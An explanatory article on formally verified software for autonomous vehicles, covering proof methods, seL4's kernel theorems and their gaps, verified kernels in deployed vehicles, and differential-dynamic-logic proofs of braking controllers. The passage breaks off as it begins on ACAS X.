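# Formally verified software for safety-critical autonomous systems, and who pays for it

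## What does it mean to prove that software is correct?

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program, or a model of a program, satisfies a stated property in every case the model covers. Testing, by contrast, checks the software's output only for chosen inputs. Such proofs go back to at least the 1960s, according to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an article by the developers of a verified operating system kernel, but for a long time they were too limited to be of much use in building real systems. Programs now check the proofs step by step and also find a good part of them. In February 2017, an autonomous Boeing helicopter flew with formally verified software on board.

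### The layers of a vehicle's software

An autonomous vehicle runs many programs at once, which can be pictured in layers. The operating system is at the bottom and divides the processor and memory among the programs. Its core, the kernel, runs with full hardware privileges, so a fault there can damage anything above it. A microkernel is a kernel that contains only the functions that need those privileges. The drivers are the next layer up and connect the software to devices such as cameras and network cards.

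The driving software runs above these. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (Ishii, 2026) describes how Autoware, a widely used open-source driving platform, divides the work. Perception turns raw sensor data into a model of the surroundings. Planning computes a trajectory, which is a series of waypoints, each with a position, a heading and a speed. Control turns the waypoints into a steering angle and an acceleration, by default about every 0.03 seconds. Many designs add a runtime monitor, which checks during operation whether a stated condition still holds.

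Verification has reached these layers very unevenly. Kernels are the furthest along, especially seL4. Drivers lag well behind, although Zhao, Tanaka and colleagues point out in *Verifying Device Drivers with Pancake* (2025) that driver bugs are the leading cause of operating system compromises. Their 411-line Ethernet driver is, to their knowledge, the first verified driver for a non-trivial device. For monitors, *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) describes CopilotVerifier, which checks the C code that a tool generates from a monitor's description. In the control layer, most of the proofs concern mathematical models of controllers. Ishii proved properties of such a model, then compared the running Autoware code with it in simulation, and notes that few works verify the controller code of a practical driving system.

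Planning has had less attention, though Ishii cites a formalisation of traffic rules over abstract models of roads and vehicles. Perception is harder to verify because it usually relies on a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training on data. Nobody has managed to define a pedestrian in terms of pixels, so there is no exact specification to prove the network against. Most proofs about the other layers assume that perception works. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) surveyed 104 papers on systems that combine software with physical motion and found that the papers frequently underspecify their assumptions about sensing and perception.

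### What a proof is about

Proving software correct means proving that it meets a specification, which is a precise statement of what the software must do or must never do, written in a notation with an exact mathematical meaning. A specification can be modest ("this program never reads outside its own memory") or complete. Functional correctness means that the specification allows everything the code can do, which is a very strong claim when the specification is complete. As the seL4 project notes, a proof of functional correctness rules out whole classes of common error, such as writing past the end of a block of memory, without separate proofs, because no specification permits them.

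Proofs of functional correctness usually work by refinement. A program refines a more abstract model if each behaviour of the program is also a behaviour of the model. The program therefore can't do anything the model can't do, so engineers can reason about the short model and apply the result to the long program. Refinements can also be chained, from a specification to C code and from C code to the binary that the processor runs. The difficulty depends a good deal on how short the specification can be. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), in *The HACMS program*, compare a compiler with a kernel. One sentence can specify a correct compiler: its output refines its input. They say no such sentence exists for a microkernel, and suggest this as one reason why the seL4 microkernel took so much more effort than CompCert, a verified C compiler.

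For software that runs indefinitely, most proofs rest on an invariant, a condition that is true at the start and that every step preserves. Ishii gives a small example with continuous motion. A particle starts at the point (1, 0) and moves according to

x′ = ux + y,  y′ = −x + uy,

where a controller picks a new value of u at every step, never above zero. Does the particle stay within distance 1 of the origin? Simulation cannot settle it, since the controller has infinitely many choices. The invariant x² + y² ≤ 1 can. It holds at the start, and the rate of change of x² + y² works out to 2u(x² + y²), which is never positive when u ≤ 0. So no sequence of choices, however perverse, takes the particle outside the circle.

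Every proof also depends on a trusted computing base, which is everything that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold, including unverified software and hardware. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) reports a correctness proof for a small operating system kernel called xv6 and lists the proof's trusted base. The list includes a formal model of the RISC-V processor, the tool that translates this model for the proof checker, the core of the checker, and a Python script that converts the kernel's binary into a form the checker can read. It also includes models of the memory, the devices and power failure. The researchers ran conformance tests on this model of the machine, but they say the tests do not cover every case.

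One more distinction runs through the whole subject. Safety means that the vehicle causes no accident; security means that no hostile party takes it over. Safety engineers have traditionally planned for random, independent failures. An attacker is neither random nor independent, and as Fisher and colleagues put it, can deliberately drive a system into its failure modes. The Boeing helicopter shows how far apart the two can be. Its designers had built it for safety and it had flown autonomously for years, yet in 2013 professional attackers working for DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, got far enough into its software that they could have crashed it or sent it wherever they liked. (Logicians use "safety property" more broadly, for any claim that something bad never happens, and "liveness" for a claim that something good eventually does.)

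### The tools, from least effort to most

Fisher and colleagues chart the main families of tools on two axes, the effort a tool requires and the strength of its guarantees. They call the chart notional, so it shows a general trend rather than exact distances. Type systems are at the low end of both axes, proof assistants are at the high end, and the rest lie in between.

A type system classifies the values in a program and rejects operations that do not fit, such as treating a number as a memory address. The compiler runs the check every time, so it takes almost no effort per line and scales to any amount of code. Richer type systems rule out more errors. Rust tracks which part of a program owns each piece of memory, and Ivory, the language the helicopter's engineers used for communication and mission software, guarantees memory safety. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* reports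 that this gives assurance that the component will not crash, but no high assurance that it computes the right thing. Zhao and colleagues add that driver code has to access hardware in ways that safe languages forbid, so it ends up in "unsafe" sections, where the guarantees no longer apply.

Static analysis examines code without running it. An analyser is sound if it never misses an error of the kind it looks for, though it may raise false alarms. Fisher and colleagues give the example of Facebook's INFER, which took four hours to analyse the company's whole Android and iOS code base but under ten minutes to analyse a single change. That was fast enough for Facebook to make every developer deal with its findings before submitting new code. The tradeoff is that INFER checks only weak properties, the absence of null pointer errors and resource leaks, which don't guarantee that a program will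 steer a vehicle safely.

Model checking searches every state that a model of the system can reach for one that violates the specification. If it finds one, the tool returns the sequence of steps that leads there, which engineers tend to find more persuasive than a theorem. Amazon Web Services adopted model checking because its systems are so large that one-in-a-million coincidences happen every second, and testing was missing them. The method is limited by the number of states, which multiplies with each component that runs at the same time. Users therefore often check a simplified design, and the result applies to that design rather than to the code. Some tools check code directly, and Ishii cites a group that applied one to an adaptive cruise control.

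Automatic solvers take a logical formula and search for values that make it true. To prove a property, a tool uses the solver to search for an input that violates it; if the solver establishes that none exists, the property holds. When variables can only be true or false, no known method is fast in every case, but heuristics handle many practical instances well and have improved quickly. On the same 2011 computer, the best solver of 2002 needed about 1,000 seconds for 80 competition problems, and the best of 2011 needed about 40 seconds. SMT solvers extend the method to integers and arrays. The programmer annotates each function with a contract: a "requires" line states what must hold when other code calls the function, and an "ensures" line states what will hold when it returns. Zhao and colleagues verified their Ethernet driver this way, with 558 lines of annotation for 411 lines of code.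 A team member with no earlier verification experience did the work in about three person-months.

In a proof assistant such as Isabelle/HOL, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Lean, a person, or lately an AI system, writes the proof, and a small trusted core checks each step. Users can prove almost anything that mathematics can express, including full functional correctness, but the work is laborious. In 2017 Fisher and colleagues put the practical limit at around 100,000 lines of code and the required expertise at PhD level. Trusting the checker is less of a worry than newcomers expect, because the core is small and others can reimplement it independently. Lean (2026) lists several such reimplementations. The checker's settings still matter, as Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows by describing how a security firm got Lean to accept an absurd "proof"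 of the theorem in September 2026. The trick relied on an option that adds Lean's compiler to the trusted base, not on a fault in the core, and Lean's own listing of the proof's axioms showed the extra axiom.

### A worked example: the steering check

Suppose a vehicle accepts a steering command u only if its absolute value, abs(u), is at most 30. The command is a 16-bit signed integer, which runs from −32,768 to 32,767, so −32,768 has no positive counterpart. If arithmetic wraps around at the ends of the range, negating −32,768 to get its absolute value gives −32,768 again. Because that is less than 30, the vehicle accepts the most extreme turn the format can express.

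Random testing will probably miss this fault. Only one input in 65,536 triggers it, so a thousand random tests find it with probability 1 − (1 − 1/65,536)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1.5%. A 50% chance of finding it requires about 45,000 tests. An experienced tester would try the extreme values first, and a computer can run all 65,536 inputs in a moment. But testing every input quickly becomes impractical as the inputs get larger. Two 32-bit inputs have about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ combinations, which would take nearly 600 years to test at a billion per second.

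The proof that every accepted command lies between −30 and 30 has two cases. If u is zero or positive, abs(u) is u and the claim follows immediately. If u is negative, abs(u) is −u, and the proof has to get from "−u is at most 30" to "u is at least −30". That step is trivial for ordinary integers, but for 16-bit integers it fails at exactly one value, u = −32,768, which a solver reports. The flaw is common enough that *Proof of Programs with Frama-C* (Kosmatov, Prevosto and Signoles, 2013) includes the failed proof of a 32-bit abs as an exercise.

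There are two ways to repair it. Gobra's *Basic Specifications*, a tutorial for a verifier of programs in the language Go, keeps abs as it is and adds a "requires" line that excludes the smallest integer. That is legitimate, but every caller must then prove that it never passes that value, which is awkward for a command that arrives from another component. Here it is simpler to avoid the negation altogether:

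```
// faulty: accepts -32768
func accept(u int16) bool {
    return abs(u) <= 30
}

// corrected, with its contract
//@ ensures res == (-30 <= u && u <= 30)
func accept(u int16) (res bool) {
    return -30 <= u && u <= 30
}
```

The corrected contract has no "requires" line because it holds for all 65,536 inputs. Its "ensures" line is also stronger than the claim above that every accepted command lies between −30 and 30. A function that rejected every command would satisfy that claim, but the vehicle could not steer.

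No tool could have pointed that out, because the weaker claim is provable. No proof shows that 30 is the right limit at motorway speed, or that the sender and receiver both use degrees. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) lists what human reviewers must still determine after the checker accepts a proof: whether the specification is right, whether it states the right set of properties for the code, and which assumptions the proof relies on.

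### The form of every result

Every result in this field shows that a model of the system has some property under certain assumptions. As Li and colleagues put it, if the model has a property, and the assumptions that tie the model to the real system and its surroundings hold, then the real system has the corresponding property. If one of those assumptions fails, the theorem is still true of the model but no longer guarantees anything about the vehicle. Li and colleagues found 423 distinct assumptions in the 104 papers they surveyed, and no proof can remove every assumption. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* notes, for example, that the proof no longer applies to a system if a cosmic ray flips a bit in its memory.

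For the steering check, the model is 16-bit arithmetic as the programming language defines it, and the property is the "ensures" line. The assumptions include that the compiler is correct, that the processor works as its manual describes, and that no other program on the same computer overwrites u after the check and before the steering motor receives it. The last assumption is easy to overlook, and it depends on the operating system to keep programs out of one another's memory.

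## What has been proved about operating systems for autonomous vehicles?

The kernel must keep other programs from overwriting u. It uses the processor's memory protection to confine each program to its own memory, and it carries messages between programs. This provides isolation, which means that one program can read or affect another only through permitted channels. Isolation allows a small verified program to share a computer with millions of lines of unverified code. But a fault in the kernel can break the isolation of every program at once, so the kernel has to be verified first.

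A kernel's size limits whether anyone can verify it. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, applies the usual estimate of one to three bugs per thousand lines to mainstream operating systems, which have tens of millions of lines, and concludes that they contain thousands of faults. Safety-critical systems generally use a microkernel instead, which has around a thousandth of the code and therefore fewer faults, though not zero. QNX, a commercial microkernel system, runs in more than 275 million cars, according to a speaker in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026). Heiser notes that QNX has had critical vulnerabilities, as have its competitors INTEGRITY and Lynx. The seL4 microkernel, which Heiser helped to create, has only 10,000 to 12,000 lines.

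### seL4's theorems

In an example vehicle, the radio component receives an operator's commands over a network and contains a lot of unverified code. The steering component contains the check and is the only program with access to the steering motor. One message channel leads from the radio component to the steering component. An attacker has taken over the radio component and can make it run any code.

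seL4 controls access with capabilities. A capability is a token, stored inside the kernel, that refers to one object (a page of memory, say, or a channel) and records what its holder may do with it. The radio component holds capabilities for its own memory and for sending on the channel. The steering component holds capabilities for its own memory, for receiving on the channel and for the motor's control registers. A program can't touch an object for which it holds no capability.

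**Abstract specification to C code.** The central theorem, complete since July 2009, is functional correctness, meaning that the kernel's C code does only what its specification allows. An attacker in the radio component can make any system call with any arguments, including absurd lengths and addresses. Many takeovers of ordinary kernels begin this way, when an oversized message overruns a buffer inside the kernel and the attacker's data runs as code with full hardware privileges. The theorem rules this out because the specification defines a result for every call, and that result is never a corrupted kernel. The proof has two stages, with a more detailed design between the specification and the C code.

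Functional correctness alone does not protect the steering component, because even a specification that let every program write anywhere could be implemented correctly. The researchers therefore proved further theorems about the specification. These theorems also hold for the C code because the code refines the specification.

Authority confinement is the invariant that if capabilities start within a stated access policy, they stay within it after every kernel operation. Programs on seL4 can copy capabilities, pass them on and derive new ones, so without this invariant, the attacker might collect more through a long series of individually legal calls, even if the radio component starts with the right set. A derived capability never carries more rights than the original, which helps maintain the invariant. The policy must also satisfy certain conditions. If the channel also let the radio component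 pass capabilities to the steering component, the two would count as a single unit of trust, and the theorem would not guarantee isolation between them.

The **integrity** theorem guarantees that while the radio component runs, the only data that can change are data the policy allows it to change, including any changes the kernel makes on its behalf. The steering check needs this theorem because it means the attacker cannot overwrite u. The theorem does not restrict what the attacker puts in a permitted message, so the radio component can still send a command of 30 at every step, and the steering component will accept it.

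The project groups integrity with a related property, availability, which means that one program cannot interfere with another's access to resources. For memory, this follows from seL4's unusual design, in which the kernel has no memory pool of its own after startup. A program must supply memory from its own allocation for anything it has the kernel create, such as a new thread. The attacker can therefore exhaust the radio component's memory but not the steering component's.

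**Confidentiality.** Suppose the steering component also keeps a record of where the vehicle has been. The channel leads only from the radio component to the steering component, so the record should not leak back. Under a theorem from 2013, a program cannot learn another's data through the kernel unless the policy allows it. A developer could easily miss that, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, this holds between the domains of seL4's domain scheduler, not between arbitrary threads. Domains take turns on the processor according to a fixed schedule. Without a fixed schedule, the radio component could infer what the steering component was doing from when it got its own turn.

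Confidentiality is also harder to preserve under refinement than integrity. If a specification leaves a choice open, such as which thread runs next, code can leak a secret by basing the choice on it and still refine the specification. The researchers had to remove such open choices before the theorem could carry over to the code.

**C code to binary.** The compiler that turns the C code into a binary, usually GCC for seL4, has hundreds of thousands of lines of code and may contain bugs. The C language is also ambiguous in places, so even a correct compiler could give the code a different meaning from the one used in the proof. Nick Spinale, who maintains the tools for checking this step, describes how they work in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2025 Abstracts* (2025). A verified decompiler translates the binary into a simple intermediate language. A verified translator converts the C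 code into the same language, using the meaning that the correctness proof gives to C. SMT solvers then check that the binary's version refines the C version. If GCC has introduced an error into the kernel, this last check fails. Developers can therefore keep using GCC without having to trust it.

According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026), GCC 14.2 miscompiled seL4_Yield on RISC-V. Programs call this function to give up the processor. It belongs to the library that programs use to call the kernel, and the binary proof doesn't cover that library.

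**System initialisation.** If a developer mistakenly gives the radio component a capability to write to the steering component's memory, even a correct kernel will allow the write. To prevent this, seL4 has a language called capDL, in which developers list every object in the system and which components hold which capabilities. An initialiser program reads the list at startup, creates the objects and hands out the capabilities. The theorem is that the running system matches the list. A person still has to check that the list describes the intended system, but that is easier than checking the code that sets the system up.

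**Worst-case execution time.** None of these theorems covers timing, and a steering command that arrives late can be as bad as a wrong one. The steering component has to wait while the kernel handles a call from the radio component. Worst-case execution time analysis puts an upper bound on that wait for every kernel operation. *The seL4 verification project*, by Trustworthy Systems, the UNSW Sydney group that created seL4, describes this analysis as the first published complete timing analysis of a protected multitasking kernel. It applied to the ARM11, a now mostly obsolete processor, and went out of date when Arm stopped publishing how long each instruction takes. Heiser wrote in March 2026 that his group had re-established the analysis on open-source RISC-V processors. The whole result depends on reliable bounds for individual instructions, and his summit abstract that September still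 listed finding them among the group's current activities.

### Which proofs hold on which processors

Each proof applies to particular kernel configurations on particular processors. The table combines the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* with later announcements in its *seL4 News* and RISC-V International's (2021) announcement of the binary proof for RISC-V. A dash means the project lists no such proof.

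| Processor architecture | Specification to C | Integrity | Confidentiality | C to binary | Initialisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm, 32-bit | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Arm, 32-bit, with virtualisation | yes | – | – | – | – |
| Arm, 64-bit | yes | yes | yes | – | – |
| RISC-V, 64-bit | yes | yes | yes | yes | – |
| x86, 64-bit | yes | – | – | – | – |

The newest seL4 proof establishes confidentiality on 64-bit Arm. Proofcraft, a company founded by the leaders of seL4's verification, announced it in the second half of 2026. It completes the isolation proofs, at the level of C code, for one of the most widely used processor families. The seL4 project lists the full set of proofs only for 32-bit Arm. The x86 proof covers a kernel without the fast path, an optimised route for the most common messages.

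Even within one architecture, seL4's proofs used to hold only on certain circuit boards, because they depended on details such as the memory addresses of devices. When Proofcraft began to generalise the proofs, seL4 ran on 29 platforms and the proofs covered five of them. Gerwin Klein of Proofcraft reported in 2025 that coverage of the Arm platforms had risen from 13% to 90% in a year, and that one new platform had needed no work from proof engineers. According to the seL4 Foundation's *Development Roadmap*, verification now supports every Arm platform.

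Several things that an autonomous vehicle is likely to need are still partly or wholly outside the proofs.

**Mixed-criticality scheduling.** A vehicle's computer runs urgent and less urgent tasks side by side. If the urgent task always runs first, a control loop that holds the processor for 20 milliseconds can cause the computer to lose network packets. MCS, a newer version of seL4, instead gives each task a processor budget. In Heiser's example, the loop needs 20 milliseconds of processor time in every 100, and an Ethernet driver may use at most 2 microseconds in every 10, or 20% of the processor. If nothing else interrupts the loop, it finishes within 20/0.8 = 25 milliseconds, plus the kernel's own overhead, even if an attacker controls the driver.

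By July 2026 Proofcraft had proved functional correctness for MCS on RISC-V, and in doing so had found a number of bugs that the developers fixed. Proofcraft is now porting the proof to 64-bit Arm, and the roadmap lists completion for the third quarter of 2027. The project has not announced integrity or confidentiality proofs for this version.

**Multicore processors.** The proofs assume that the kernel runs on one core, which makes them much simpler because nothing else can happen while the kernel is in the middle of an operation. seL4 can also run on several cores, using a lock that lets one core into the kernel at a time, but this configuration has no proof. The developers now favour a "multikernel", in which each core runs its own copy of the kernel with its own share of the resources, so much of the single-core reasoning still applies. The multikernel may also be faster, since Guangtao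 Zhu of UNSW Sydney found that the lock can add around 50% to the time critical operations take. The multikernel proof is on the roadmap for the third quarter of 2028.

Programs that take turns on a processor share its caches, which hold recently used data. When the steering component runs, it pushes some of the radio component's data out of the cache. An attacker who controls the radio component can measure which of its memory accesses have become slow and infer what the steering component was doing. The confidentiality theorem doesn't rule out this timing channel, because the formal model of the processor leaves out how long instructions take. UNSW Sydney has designed mechanisms to close such channels, called time protection, and is working on the proofs. A one-way channel also needs protection, because the receiver could use timing to signal back to the sender. Rob Sison's talk at the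 seL4 Foundation's 2026 summit covered ways to prevent this.

Network cards and cameras often write straight into memory without going through the processor. If an attacker can program the network card to write into the steering component's memory, the kernel's memory protection won't prevent it. Many computers have a hardware unit, the IOMMU, that restricts where devices may write. seL4 can use it on some of them, but none of the verified configurations includes the IOMMU. A system builder therefore has to show separately that no untrusted program can make a device access memory it shouldn't.

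As of 2026, carmakers can run seL4 with time budgets on several 64-bit Arm cores, but no version that supports this combination has a complete proof.

### Faults in the code without a proof

The seL4 Foundation reports no functional correctness defect in the verified code since 2009, but it has fixed security faults in unverified configurations. The Foundation's *seL4 Version 13.0.0 Release* (July 2024) fixed a null pointer error that let a program crash the kernel on Arm processors with several cores and virtualisation. A proof of functional correctness would have ruled out this error, but that configuration had no proof. Version 16 fixed a worse fault in an unverified x86 configuration, where a malicious virtual machine and the program that managed it could together run any code with the kernel's privileges.

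Version 16 also fixed two bugs that affected verified configurations. On 32-bit Arm, a program with enough capabilities could ask the kernel to perform cache maintenance on memory that was no longer mapped. This caused a processor fault inside the kernel and crashed the whole system. Every earlier version had the bug, including in the configuration with the full set of proofs. The theorem was still true, because the proof assumes that the cache operations work. The second bug was that the kernel failed to switch a register properly between virtual machines on some Arm configurations, so one virtual machine could overwrite another's value. The proof also assumes that these registers are switched correctly.

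Systems built with the project's standard frameworks were safe from the cache bug, because those frameworks don't give components the capabilities needed to trigger it. But the episode suggests that the assumptions deserve as much attention as the proofs. The developers have since audited code that the proofs don't cover, in both verified and unverified configurations, and released the fixes in version 17. They credit Anthropic, an AI company, with reporting several of the issues.

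### What runs above the kernel

seL4 has no file system, no networking and no device drivers. Heiser calls it "the assembly language of OSes", and says that building a good system directly on it takes rare expertise. Two frameworks make this easier. In CAmkES, developers describe the components of a system and the connections between them, and the framework generates the code that links them. Microkit is a newer and simpler framework for systems whose components are fixed in advance, which suits most embedded computers. The radio and steering components would each be a separate "protection domain" in Microkit, and a short system description would declare the channel between them.

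LionsOS, an operating system from UNSW Sydney, is made of many small Microkit components. A driver is one component, and the code that shares a device among several programs is another. Most components have fewer than 500 lines of code. A second-year student wrote the LionsOS driver for one common Ethernet controller, which has 569 lines, compared with 4,775 for the Linux driver. If a device has no LionsOS driver, LionsOS can run a Linux driver inside a virtual machine, but Heiser advises against this for safety-critical devices because the driver then depends on a great deal of unverified Linux code.

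Splitting a system into small components also makes it easier to verify. Heiser estimates that verification effort grows with the square of a specification's size, n. Splitting the specification into k equal modules would reduce the effort from n² to k(n/k)² = n²/k, so ten modules would take a tenth of the work. He calls this highly optimistic, since the modules' specifications add up to more than the original. Splitting helps with components that run on top of the seL4 kernel, because seL4 enforces the boundaries between them, but it wouldn't help much with the kernel itself, whose functions depend heavily on one another. Heiser expects the verification of LionsOS to be complete in 2027.

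Some of these components are written in Pancake, a language that UNSW Sydney and its partners designed to make low-level code easier to verify. Pancake has a verified compiler. Zhao and colleagues verified their Ethernet driver using a tool that translates Pancake programs for an SMT-based verifier. The hardest part of a driver proof may be describing the device. Engineers normally take the description from the manufacturer's datasheet, but Liam Murphy of UNSW Sydney warns that datasheets are often wrong or incomplete. His group is extracting specifications from the hardware design instead, which is possible only because the chip is open source.

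Most vehicles use proprietary chips and already have drivers written in C. At the 2026 summit, Gus O'Hanley of Galois, a formal methods company, described how his team used a tool called CN to verify an existing C driver for a deployed system. They reconstructed a model of the device from Intel's datasheet and replaced the calls to seL4 with minimal specifications, so the result depends on both the model and the specifications.

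Nobody has yet joined such proofs into one theorem about a whole system. Thomas Sewell and Rob Sison, who work on this for LionsOS, said in 2025 that assembling a multi-component system verified throughout to the kernel's standard "remains to be solved". The kernel's proof can treat each kernel call as a single uninterrupted step. Proofs about components above the kernel can't do this, because the kernel may stop one component at any point and run another.

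Regulators also want evidence about how a product was designed. Kry10, which sells an seL4-based operating system called KOS, presented a safety manual for KOS in 2026. The manual's typical case is a machine that must stop when a person comes too close. Engineers first develop the machine's ordinary functions, then develop the function that stops it, and finally protect the stopping function against hazards such as corrupted memory, a failed process or faulty inputs. Much of the argument for the last step rests on seL4's isolation, and KOS adds monitoring and restarts failed processes. The manual explains how to build a system that could be certified, but it is not itself a certificate.

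### Other verified kernels

seL4 isn't the only verified kernel, and others are ahead of it in some respects. CertiKOS, from Yale University, has the multicore proof that seL4 lacks. In 2016 Gu and colleagues proved functional correctness for a version with about 6,500 lines of C and assembly, in which several cores can work inside the kernel at once. They divided the kernel into many thin layers and proved each one correct using only the specification of the layer below. It is a research kernel, without seL4's range of supported hardware or its commercial users.

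ProvenCore is a commercial operating system from the French company Prove & Run. Its main proof shows isolation, meaning that processes cannot read or change one another's data except through permitted channels. It is certified at EAL7, the highest level of Common Criteria, the international scheme for evaluating security products. It usually has a narrower role than seL4, running security services such as key storage in a protected part of the processor while Linux or Android runs everything else.

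The newest group uses Rust and Verus, a tool that checks contracts on Rust code with an SMT solver. Chen and colleagues used Verus to prove the functional correctness of Atmosphere, a microkernel they presented in 2025. The solver automates much of the proof work that seL4's engineers did by hand, but it becomes part of the trusted computing base and is far larger than the core of a proof assistant. Atmosphere is still a research system. The engineering company DornerWorks has also applied Verus to a firewall that runs on seL4, between a network driver and a virtual machine.

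Heiser argues that seL4 still has one advantage over all other verified kernels, its use of capabilities. He says the others are exposed to "confused deputy" attacks because they use access-control lists, which record who may use each object. In such an attack, a program without access to a file gets a privileged service to overwrite it using the service's own rights. With capabilities, the caller must supply the right to the file with its request. The difference in design is real, but Heiser is comparing his own kernel with its rivals, and a service can also be written to check its callers' rights.

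### Verified kernels in vehicles

seL4 has flown on a helicopter and a small quadcopter in DARPA's research, and most of its documented uses in autonomous machines since then have also been military prototypes. Collins Aerospace, an American aircraft supplier, has put its mission software for groups of drones on seL4. In 2025 Darren Cofer of Collins reported that the combined system had completed a mission in simulation with the real computer hardware in the loop. The mission software ran unmodified inside a virtual machine, so seL4 controls what goes in and out of it but proves nothing about the decisions it makes. DornerWorks has adapted the Throwbot 3, a small reconnaissance robot that soldiers and police throw into buildings. Another project, ARSENAL, is moving the software of the US Army's robotic ground vehicles from Linux to seL4 and had reached the proof-of-concept stage by 2026.

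The largest reported civilian use of seL4 is in cars from the Chinese manufacturer NIO. Ning Qu, who leads NIO's platform software team, confirms in *seL4 in Software-defined Vehicles* (2024) that the L60, a car from NIO's ONVO brand, went into mass production in September 2024 with SkyOS-M, an operating system based on seL4. Two or three people started SkyOS-M in 2021, and the team later grew to about 40.

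The same slides give a figure of more than 600,000 vehicles, but this counts cars with any part of SkyOS, a family of operating systems and supporting software, and NIO had been shipping other parts since 2022. NIO's overview of the family labels only SkyOS-M and a virtualisation layer, SkyOS-H, as based on seL4. In 2024 SkyOS-M handled body control, which usually means functions such as doors, windows and lights. Qu named autonomous driving as a possible later use and safety certification of the core services as future work. He did not say which configuration of seL4 the cars run, so it is unclear how many of the proofs apply to them.

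## What can be proved about the software that steers and brakes?

A verified kernel can deliver a braking command intact, but it doesn't ensure that braking was the right decision. The right decision depends on the car's speed, its distance from the obstacle and the strength of its brakes, so a proof that the decision is correct has to include the physics. Engineers model this with a hybrid system, which combines discrete software decisions with continuous physical motion.

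### A car approaching an obstacle

A car drives at speed v towards a stationary obstacle a distance d away. At least once every e seconds, the controller reads v and d and decides either to accelerate at A or to brake at B. The car then keeps that acceleration until the next decision. When is it safe to accelerate?

A car braking at B needs a distance of v²/(2B) to stop, so the gap must satisfy d ≥ v²/(2B) at every moment, or no later decision can prevent a collision. Checking this condition before accelerating isn't enough to keep it true. Suppose v = 20 m/s, A = 2 m/s², B = 5 m/s² and e = 0.1 s, and the gap is 40 m, exactly the stopping distance. The check passes and the car accelerates for 0.1 seconds, covering 2.01 m and reaching 20.2 m/s. It now needs 40.8 m to stop but has only 37.99 m. Even with full braking from then on, it hits the obstacle at about 5.3 m/s.

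The controller has to look one cycle ahead. In a full cycle of acceleration the car covers e·v + A·e²/2 and reaches a speed of v + A·e, from which it must still be able to stop:

d ≥ e·v + A·e²/2 + (v + A·e)²/(2B).

Expanding the square gives v²/(2B) + (A/B)(A·e²/2 + e·v) for the last term, so the condition becomes

d ≥ v²/(2B) + (A/B + 1)(A·e²/2 + e·v).

With the numbers above, this is 40 + 1.4 × 2.01, or about 42.8 m. The extra 2.8 m is needed because the software decides only ten times a second.

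The proof that the car never hits the obstacle uses d ≥ v²/(2B) as its invariant. If the controller accelerates, the condition guarantees that the invariant holds at the end of the cycle. It also holds at every earlier moment, because a shorter burst of acceleration uses up less of the gap. If the controller brakes, the gap d and the stopping distance v²/(2B) both shrink at rate v, since v′ = −B and the derivative of v²/(2B) is v·v′/B = −v. Their difference stays constant, so the invariant still holds.

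If the car starts with a gap of 43 m, it is allowed to accelerate, which leaves it with 40.99 m at 20.2 m/s. At that speed it would need a gap of about 43.6 m to accelerate again, so it must brake, and it stops 19 cm short of the obstacle. This assumes that the invariant held at the start. As *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic* (2022) points out, no controller can guarantee safety from a state that already violates the safety constraint.

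### Differential dynamic logic and KeYmaera X

Differential dynamic logic, or dL, is a logic for proving such claims by machine. André Platzer developed it, and its main tool is the proof assistant KeYmaera X. In dL, the car is a short program in which one of the statements is a differential equation:

```
( ( ?(d ≥ v²/(2B) + (A/B + 1)(A·e²/2 + e·v)); a := A
    ∪  a := −B );
  t := 0;
  { d′ = −v, v′ = a, t′ = 1  &  v ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ e }
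)*
```

The question mark denotes a test, and any run that fails it is discarded. The symbol ∪ denotes a free choice, so the car may brake at any time but may accelerate only if it passes the test. The last statement lets time pass for at most e seconds, during which the car cannot reverse, and the star repeats the whole program any number of times. If "car" stands for this program, the formula [car] d ≥ 0 means that d ≥ 0 holds after every run. Angle brackets would mean that it holds after at least one run. The safety theorem is that if d ≥ v²/(2B) at the start and the constants have sensible signs, then [car] d ≥ 0 is true.

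A real controller would adjust its acceleration more smoothly. If we replace "a := A" with a choice of any acceleration between −B and A, the theorem remains true and covers every controller that follows the test, however it picks a value. *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving* uses free choice in the same way so that one proof covers many designs.

The proof in KeYmaera X starts with the rule for loops. As Bohrer (2022) explains in *Chemical Case Studies in KeYmaera X*, the invariant must hold at the start, still hold after each pass through the loop, and imply the safety claim. The prover can either solve the differential equation or compare rates of change, as in the braking case above. This leaves formulas in real-number arithmetic. Quantifier elimination can in principle decide any such formula, but its running time grows so fast with the number of variables that people often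 have to simplify the formula first. KeYmaera X typically uses Wolfram's algebra software for this step, so the guarantee depends on that software as well as on KeYmaera X's own small trusted core.

For a car, the computing time is modest, though people take far longer to find the right formula. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) uses a safe-distance formula containing a term of the form (A/B + 1)(A·e²/2 + e·v). KeYmaera X took 14.5 seconds, including 9.9 seconds of arithmetic, to prove that the car's motion preserves the formula. The proof expands to 17,456 elementary steps.

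A bad controller can also be proved safe. *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic* (2022) examines models in which the environment sets a new obstacle position in each cycle, under the assumption that the car can still stop in time. If the controller drives too fast to stop, the model discards the run, so a proof that uses only the weak invariant "the car has not passed the obstacle" succeeds. Proving the stronger invariant v² ≤ 2B·d fixes this by requiring the controller to ensure that the car can stop.

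### The ACAS X proofs

By 2012, researchers had used dL and an earlier version of the prover on lane controllers, road intersections, lifts and surgical robots. ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for airliners, was a harder test because they hadn't designed it themselves. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) developed it and also funded the proofs. When another aircraft, the "intruder", comes too close, ACAS X gives the pilot one of 16 vertical instructions, or advisories, such as "do not climb" or "climb at 1,500 feet per minute". The advisories are meant to keep the intruder from coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time, which counts as a near mid-air collision.

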